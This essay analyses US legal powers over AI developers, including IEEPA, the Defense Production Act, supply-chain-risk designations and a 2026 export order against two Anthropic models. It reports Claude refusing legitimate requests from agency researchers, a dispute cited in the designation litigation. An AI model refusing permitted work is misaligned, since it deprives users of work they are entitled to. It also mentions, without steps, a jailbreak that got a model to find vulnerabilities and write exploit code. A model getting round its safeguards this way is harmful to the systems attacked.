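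A president might cite IEEPA to make an American developer transfer a permanent copy of its weights to the government, because a Canadian pension fund owns some of the developer's shares. The statute does contain the words "direct and compel" and "transfer". The developer could invoke the major questions doctrine, but the confiscation clause gives it a better argument. In that clause, Congress separately let the government take foreign property, but only from foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack. It would be odd if the general power let the President take an American company's property for the government's use without any attack. Kagan and the justices who joined her could accept this argument because it doesn't rely on a special doctrine.

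### TikTok, WeChat and the exemption for information

IEEPA exempts several things from the President's control, including personal communications that transfer nothing of value, some humanitarian donations and ordinary travel. The most important exemption for AI covers "information or informational materials". The President can't regulate or prohibit their import or export, "directly or indirectly", whatever their format. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. Its examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

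In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department then banned American app stores from offering them and American companies from providing much of their technical support. The government said it was regulating business transactions, not what users said or watched.

Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on TikTok that September. He found that the ban probably exceeded the authority granted by IEEPA, because cutting off the service would indirectly stop the import and export of users' videos and personal messages. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the remaining restrictions in a case brought by three people who made TikTok videos. She also relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Nichols blocked the same restrictions in December.

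Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on different grounds. She found that it raised serious free-speech questions under the First Amendment, because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app. Her ruling is therefore weaker evidence about what IEEPA itself allows.

All these rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before any appeals court had settled the issue. Congress later passed a separate law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The IEEPA exemption restricts the President's use of IEEPA and has no effect on other statutes.

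### Are weights informational materials?

A weights file consists of numbers, which are information in the ordinary sense, and the statute covers information in any format or medium. A developer could add that Congress listed CD-ROMs, which often carried software in 1994, and that the TikTok judges readily applied the exemption to a modern online service.

The government would point out that the listed examples mostly hold content that people read, watch or hear. People rarely study a weights file. They load it onto chips to do work, which makes it more like a machine part than a film. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold planning software to Iran. The court accepted a Treasury rule that limits the exemption to materials already complete at the time of the transaction. A finished, stored model could satisfy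 that rule, but a promise to adapt the model for a foreign customer probably could not.

The exemption also excludes exports that other laws control. The U.S. Code still refers to two sections of an export statute that Congress repealed in 2018. A developer could argue that a reference to a repealed law excludes nothing, but a court might well read it as covering the controls that replaced those sections. If so, export controls on a model would remove much of its protection under IEEPA. The case for exemption is much stronger for weights that a developer has already published for anyone to download than for secret weights, because American export rules generally don't control published software.

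A developer that won this argument might still gain little, because the exemption concerns imports and exports. An order about a copy that stays in Virginia involves neither, unless it indirectly stops the file from crossing a border. The exemption could help a developer send a spare copy abroad, but it would not clearly protect the copy in Virginia.

### Who supplies the foreign interest?

IEEPA lets the President control property only if "any foreign country or a national thereof" has "any interest" in it. The foreign party does not have to be hostile, so a Canadian's interest qualifies just as an Iranian's does. Treasury regulations typically define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". That definition is very broad, but there must still be a foreign interest in the particular property the President wants to control.

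| Foreign party | Its clearest interest | Does this bring the promised asset within IEEPA? |
|---|---|---|
| Minority investor in the developer | Its shares and dividends | Probably not the weights or chips, which belong to the company |
| Cloud host | Its machines and its contract with the developer | Yes for the compute; arguable for weights on its disks |
| Trustee | Legal title to the fund | Yes |
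| Person or charity that the fund supports | The benefit it receives | Probably, at least for that part of the fund |

The investor is the most doubtful case. Under ordinary company law, a shareholder does not own the company's assets. Treasury also automatically extends a freeze to a company only when persons whose assets are frozen own at least half of it, which suggests a limit. But the word "indirect" could support a broader claim, and some investors have more than shares. For example, a foreign lender that could seize the weights if the developer defaulted would have an interest in the weights themselves.

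A foreign cloud host's interest in its hardware differs from its interest in the weights stored there. If a Japanese company owns a data centre in Texas, the accelerators are clearly foreign property. Weights that an American developer stores there still belong to the developer, and the host normally has no right to use them. The government could argue that possessing the file, or having a contract to store it, gives the host an indirect interest. Whether or not that argument succeeded, freezing the machines would cut off the developer's access to that copy.

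In the example promise, the trustee spends the fund for the purposes of an AI system, M. An AI system is not a national of any country, so M's own interest does not count as a foreign interest, but the interests of the people who receive the money may well count. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), an Illinois charity argued that its frozen assets were purely American because it was an American corporation. A federal appeals court disagreed because it looked at who would benefit from the money, and the charity spent its funds on people abroad. If M asked its American trustee to support a hospital in Kenya, at least part of an otherwise American fund could fall under IEEPA.

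### Why moving the fund abroad can backfire

Suppose an American trustee holds M's fund in New York and spends it only on American projects. IEEPA does not cover the fund, because no foreigner has an interest in it. The developer then worries about a future government and moves the money to a Swiss trustee with an account in Zurich. The Swiss trustee now has legal title, which is a foreign interest in the fund.

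The transfer would expose the fund to a statute that did not previously apply to it. A president who had declared a suitable emergency could forbid the transfer before it went through. If the money had already left, he could still forbid the developer to add to the fund or help manage it. He could also freeze payments passing through American banks, which handle many international transfers in dollars.

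The move could also weaken the fund's constitutional protection. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court held in 2011 that the Treasury generally needed a warrant to freeze an American charity's assets. A foreign trustee with few American connections would have more trouble claiming the same right.

Keeping property abroad can still help its owner in some cases. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets, including those at American banks' foreign branches. A Libyan state bank had $131 million in an account at the London branch of Bankers Trust, an American bank, which refused to pay. The Libyan bank sued in London, and in 1987 an English judge ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because English law governed the account and did not recognise the American freeze as an excuse. He also ordered it to pay another $161 million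 that it should have moved from New York before the freeze.

A fund with a Swiss trustee, holdings in Swiss francs and no continuing American involvement would be even harder for the US government to control. But the developer would have to give up influence over the money. If the developer kept a veto to stop M from financing something dangerous, the government could order it to use the veto or forbid it to approve any payment.

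## 2023 to 2026: the Defense Production Act is turned on AI developers

President Biden used the Defense Production Act only to collect information from AI developers. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, he directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies training the most powerful models. In February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act much more forcefully, to make the company supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

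### Reports on training, testing and weights

Biden relied on Title VII of the act, which lets the President demand the information he needs to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. His order required developers to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the work from attackers;
- who owned and held each model's weights, and how they guarded them;
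- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

For most models, the duty began once training used more than 10^26 calculations. An accelerator that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second does about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so 20,000 of them would reach the threshold after about 145 days. Probably no model had been trained with that many calculations when Biden signed the order.

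The order required developers to report on their weights but not to hand over a copy. A later president might try to get a copy under Title VII, which also lets officials inspect a company's records and property. The developer could reply that officials can test a model's capabilities without taking a copy. A power to inspect property doesn't normally let officials take it away and use it.

Critics objected that Biden had stretched an act about defence supply to regulate AI safety. Unlike a study of an industry, the reports had no end date, and they covered models built for ordinary customers. Commerce answered that the armed forces would come to depend on commercial models, so the government had to know whether those models were safe and reliable. That fits the act's broad definition of national defence, but the same reasoning would justify permanent reports from almost any industry that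 the armed forces buy from.

Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thinks this history helps both sides in later disputes. It weakens a developer's argument that the act does not reach AI at all, but a power to demand reports doesn't establish a power to demand the model.

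### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The following year Anthropic supplied them with Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, and the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin later ruled on the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the Pentagon as a satisfied customer. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance.

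Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

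In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Rozenshtein reports a 180-day deadline.

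The Pentagon was understandably worried that a commander might discover during an operation that a supplier had stricter views than Congress and the courts, which decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. But a buyer with that worry can usually choose another product, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier.

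### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

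Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

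The two threats were contradictory, since an order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, add that Hegseth was willing to leave Claude in military networks for another six months despite the supposed danger.

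Hegseth's ban on Pentagon contractors doing business with Anthropic could have hurt the company more than losing its own contracts. Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's cloud computing, are large Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that the ban, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the computers that run its models, without the government seizing any hardware. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban.

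### Two designations and two courts

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes that let officials exclude risky suppliers from certain government systems. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the only publicly reported use of either statute until then was a 2025 order against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Challenges under FASCSA go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one before Judge Lin in California.

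| Question | Judge Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes; the statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary" | No; the statute concerns what "any person" might do |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the missed procedural steps matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
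| What happened to the designation? | Lin struck it down | The court upheld it |

On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him to say that they were "very close" to a deal. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August. The judge concluded that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had written its reasons afterwards.

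Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had no power at all to order every agency to stop using its products. She held that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The steelmakers had won with a similar claim in 1952, but they were challenging a seizure, and a president has more authority to tell officials not to buy something than to take it.

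The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Lin later found the opacity irrelevant because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any competing model.

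On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Lin gave little weight to what appear to be the same incidents. The refusals she described came from a commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped fix them. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

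The majority was right that Congress used broader words in FASCSA, which refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. The majority's view that malice is irrelevant is more doubtful. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as section 3252.

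In the majority's view, a supplier can become a security risk by openly refusing a contract term. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argued that no company could keep a commitment to safety if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might bring a designation. A developer that refused a term because of a promise to an AI system would have the same problem.

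On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since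 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, but the FASCSA designation stands. The Pentagon can therefore tell its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says contractors have no duty to remove it until a contracting officer directs them in writing.

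### What Title I could compel

Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide what the Act would have allowed. That depends on what he would have demanded. Rozenshtein assumes that Hegseth meant to use Title I, and analyses demands for faster access, access without usage limits, and retraining. A government could also demand the model's weights.

| Demand | Broad reading of Title I | Narrow reading of Title I |
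|---|---|---|
| Faster access to the model | Priority covers a service that the developer already sells | The same |
| Access without usage limits | The model is the same, and the President may set the conditions | The limits are part of what the developer sells |
| Retraining without safeguards | The act's "services" include developing a critical technology | A retrained model is a new product |
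| Delivery of the weights | The act's "services" also include delivering a critical technology | The developer does not sell weights, and a file that it can copy freely is not scarce |

The main disagreement is over whether the Act lets the government make a company accept a contract for something it doesn't ordinarily supply. James Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University and a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, has found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe it does. Baker argues that if Congress had meant this, it should have said so clearly, and it did not. The major questions doctrine also supports his reading.

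The government's strongest statutory support is the allocation power, which the President can exercise "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. However, there have been too few allocation orders to establish how far that power extends. Baker describes the language as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". That is a reason for Congress to narrow the language, but courts must still apply it as written.

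### Access without usage limits

A demand for faster access would be easy to defend. The Pentagon already uses priority orders for software and computing services, and it would only be asking for its requests to be answered before other customers'.

A demand to drop the two usage limits is harder to classify. The government would say that Claude has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract permits. Anthropic would answer that it has never offered anyone a version without those limits, so the government is asking for a new service. The company's history supports its factual claim, since even its looser rules for the Pentagon always contained both limits.

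Anthropic could normally refuse a priority order from a buyer who rejected its regular terms of sale. A government that wanted to remove the limits would therefore do better to issue an allocation order, which Anthropic could not refuse on that ground. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

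Hegseth had weakened that option, however, by telling Anthropic about all his other suppliers. Commerce's rules set a policy of using allocation only when supplies are too short for priority orders to meet defence needs, or when priority orders would cause severe and prolonged economic disruption. After his remarks, it would have been awkward for him to claim a shortage. The government could answer that no other model was as good, and a court might accept that, but it would have struggled to make that argument while also calling Claude dangerous and unnecessary.

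Even if the Pentagon had won every contract term it sought, it might not have gotten everything it wanted, because models are also trained to refuse some requests. Deleting the usage limits from the contract would not remove those refusals.

### Retraining and the Apple cases

To remove refusals that come from training, the government would have to ask for a different model. It could cite the act's definition of services, which covers any effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. Anthropic had built Claude Gov for national-security customers, so it could hardly claim it never adapts its models for the government.

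Anthropic would have the better argument, though. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted its undisputed evidence that Claude models are not updated like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model to replace the old one. An order for a service that requires a new training run and produces a model the company has never sold looks like the kind Baker thinks Congress would have had to authorise clearly.

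The closest precedents come from the FBI's attempts to unlock iPhones. In the two best-known cases, the government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders to help carry out their existing powers.

In October 2015, prosecutors in New York asked a court to order Apple to extract data from a drug dealer's phone. Apple had done this for other phones with the same operating system, so it would not have needed to write new software. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused in February 2016. He reasoned that Congress had considered the duties of technology companies and had chosen not to impose this one.

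In the same month a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple estimated this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It objected, and in March the government withdrew because it had found another way into the phone.

These cases help an AI developer less than they first appear to. The California case is the closer match for forced retraining because it required Apple to make something new, and the first judge sided with the government. The New York judge refused, but partly because the All Writs Act only fills gaps and gives no power of its own to compel production, whereas the Defense Production Act does. A developer could still cite his reluctance to find a new duty in old, general words when opposing any reading of "development" that included forced retraining.

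Retraining would also be much harder for a court to supervise than unlocking a phone, because the court would struggle to tell whether engineers who hated the work had done it well. The act doesn't let the government force those engineers to stay in their jobs.

### Is retraining compelled speech?

A developer could also invoke the First Amendment, which stops the government from forcing people to express views they reject. Anthropic chooses the values it trains Claude to follow and publishes them in Claude's constitution. If those choices are editorial, ordering a developer to train a model that assists with mass surveillance is like ordering a newspaper to rewrite its opinion page.

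The Supreme Court has given this argument some support. It held in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with a message she opposed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it recognised that a social media company can express itself through how it selects and arranges posts, though several justices questioned how far that extends to automated systems.

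*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) favours the government. Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court held that admitting recruiters was conduct rather than speech, and that nobody would mistake the army's views for the school's. Similar reasoning could apply to a model on a classified network, because the officers using it know who ordered it and why.

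The argument is therefore strongest against forced retraining, where the company's staff would have to decide what the model should value, and weak against a demand for faster access to an unchanged model. Even if a court accepted that retraining was compelled speech, the government could win by proving a compelling need that it had no less restrictive way to meet. That would be difficult while other companies were offering models on the terms the government wanted.

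Lin accepted a different argument. She ruled that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and did not consider whether training a model is speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the criticism was protected but, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, found "no causal connection" between it and the designation. A developer that refuses a demand quietly may have no First Amendment retaliation claim.

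### Delivery of the weights

Demanding the weights would avoid many of these difficulties. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, so officials or a willing contractor could remove the safeguards themselves, and the developer's engineers would not have to build or express anything. The weights also already exist, so they are harder to describe as a new product than a retrained model would be.

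The act defines services to include the "distribution, delivery, or use" of a critical technology item as well as its development. The government could add that Anthropic already provides its models to the Pentagon or to a contractor and cannot access them afterwards. Anthropic needed that evidence to show that it could not sabotage a military operation, but the same evidence would undermine a claim that it never lets a working model out of its control.

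The company could argue that the government would be demanding something different from what it supplies now. A customer that receives a model for agreed uses on an approved system has something like a licence, while having a file that officials may copy, alter and pass to others is closer to ownership. The regulation that lets a company refuse to supply an item it does not sell would support this argument, at least against a priority order.

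The developer could also argue that its weights are not scarce. Allocating something ordinarily means sharing out a limited supply, as the government did with metals during the Korean War, but the developer could make a thousand copies of its weights without depriving any customer. Under Commerce's policy on shortages, the government would have to explain what was in short supply. It could reply that too few companies were willing to sell. If that were enough, however, every refusal to sell would create a shortage, and the policy would not limit the government at all.

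Section 101(a) of the act does not mention scarcity, so this argument is stronger against Commerce's present rules than against the statute. The lapse of the requisition power in Title II may be more useful, because an order to hand over a permanent, unrestricted copy of the weights would restore much of that power through Title I. The government would answer that Title I has always made companies sell goods that the buyer keeps. But a buyer who has the weights can make any number of copies, which the army cannot do with a truck it buys under a rated order, because the seller keeps the designs and the factory.

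Setting a price would also be difficult, because the limit on what a company may charge for a rated order depends on a comparable unrated sale, and no developer of a secret model has one. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, and that the government must pay for such property if it takes it. An order that set a token price would be likely to prompt the developer to claim the rest of the model's value.

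A court might well uphold an order for a copy that stayed on a government system and served defined purposes, particularly if the developer already delivered models that way. An order for unrestricted ownership of the file would be much easier to defeat. Bullock expected a company in Anthropic's position to obey under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and to ask a judge for an emergency order within days. That would work for a change in contract terms, which the company can reverse, but it would work badly for weights, because the government would have its copy before the judge ruled. A developer ordered to hand over weights would therefore need to go to court before it complied.

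### Did the threat work?

The day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, Rozenshtein wrote that the Secretary could change Anthropic's behaviour without winning in court, as long as the threat was credible enough. Baker had made the more general point that the availability of a power is sometimes enough to get results.

The threat did not change Anthropic's position. The company refused two days later, and the administration turned to the designation instead of using the act. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and other developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, but both happened before Hegseth made the threat, so neither is evidence that it worked. OpenAI announced a classified contract on 28 February but claimed to have kept three limits of its own, two of which resembled Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein note a debate over whether those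 limits amounted to more than a promise to follow existing law.

Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence of how other companies would respond. Anthropic had publicly defended its limits for months, and most of its customers were outside the government. It could also afford two lawsuits at once and had good reason to expect a court to be sceptical. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse. Hegseth also made two threats at once, so nobody can tell how Anthropic would have responded to a carefully drafted order under the act alone.

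The outcome shows that a threat under the Defense Production Act can fail when its legal basis is doubtful and the company is willing to refuse publicly. It also shows how easily an administration can turn to another statute. The Pentagon sanctioned the company under supply-chain law, and that sanction has so far survived in one of two courts. By June 2026 the government was using export controls against the same company.

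A successful threat would probably leave less trace. If a developer complied after a private meeting, trustees and customers would have no order to challenge. The developer might also claim the act's protection from liability, since the court in *Eastern Air Lines* extended that protection to companies that followed informal requests.

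## June 2026 onward: export orders, pre-release access and proposals for state control

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and it switched off both models for every customer that night. Unlike Hegseth's threat in February, the letter was a formal order with immediate effect. It relied on export-control law, which the government normally uses to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign adversaries.

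### What the letter ordered

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer protections, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick set no end date, gave no reasons and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the export regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. That includes an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa,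 so some Anthropic staff could no longer use models they might have helped build.

Americans in the United States could still lawfully use Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A law-firm note in the National Law Review points out that many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, which may pass on questions from foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but the difficulty of checking nationality is enough to explain it.

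### The government's reasons

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

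Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, appeared before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official had earlier told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the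 release. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't judge whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models that stayed on sale.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade him to lift the restriction, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to a list of American organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

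By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. It worked in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for its testing and research. Anthropic described these as voluntary commitments that built on earlier cooperation. Even so, it had a strong reason to make them, because its best product was under an export order. The government obtained some computing time without placing a rated order.

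### How export law applies inside the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The act also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a visiting French engineer, the law treats this as sending the designs to France.

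Commerce usually makes rules for whole classes of goods, but it can also privately notify a single company, in what is known as an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies supplying particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In April 2025 the government used the same power to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and Nvidia expected this to cost it up to $5.5 billion. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

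Kessler told the committee that such a letter doesn't need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application receives. Commerce can therefore act within hours if a model is dangerous. But it can also act without any other department's agreement, and the company may first learn of the problem when it receives the order.

The letter cited two authorities, and neither fits well. The first is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used a rule about particular countries to exclude Canadians and everyone else, and notes that the letter identified no military-intelligence use. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national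 security. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that section's consultation and public-notice process.

### Is using a model an export?

A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The company has therefore exported something only if letting someone use a model "releases" the technology inside it.

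*Harvard Law Review* argues that this is a considerable stretch. Commerce said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of a deemed export. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from object code, but Commerce does not treat that possibility as a release.

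Commerce's best response is that a foreign company can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. Under that theory, Commerce could restrict instructions for making a weapon component, but it would struggle to justify cutting off a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet.

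Anthropic's foreign employees are a harder case for the company. Some of them may work with the weights directly, and giving a person the weights probably does release the technology. An order limited to those employees would have had a much better legal basis than one covering hundreds of millions of users.

In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export category specifically for the weights of advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, saying it would have stifled innovation, so in June 2026 Commerce had to rely on more general provisions.

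### Why a court might not have helped

A company that thinks an agency has acted arbitrarily normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from that law. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that Commerce had no authority to issue it. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that it could hear a claim that Commerce lacked authority, but it required the company to show an extreme error, and FedEx lost.

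That standard would favour the government in a dispute over AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. A court that agreed Commerce's reading was plausible could uphold the order even if it thought Anthropic's was better. A First Amendment claim would avoid this problem, but Anthropic would have to show that the order restricted speech.

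No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel it, according to The Next Web (2026). The company also argued that the models were informational materials, drawing on IEEPA's exemption for such materials. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The steel companies waited 55 days for their ruling in 1952, about three times as long as this order lasted. A government that keeps such orders short may never have to defend one to a final judgment.

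### An order that took nothing

Throughout those 18 days, Anthropic still owned the weights and stored them on the same computers. Officials did not copy them, and Anthropic could use its chips to run other models. The government had only forbidden certain people to use two products, but Anthropic could not identify those people, so the ban in effect applied to everyone.

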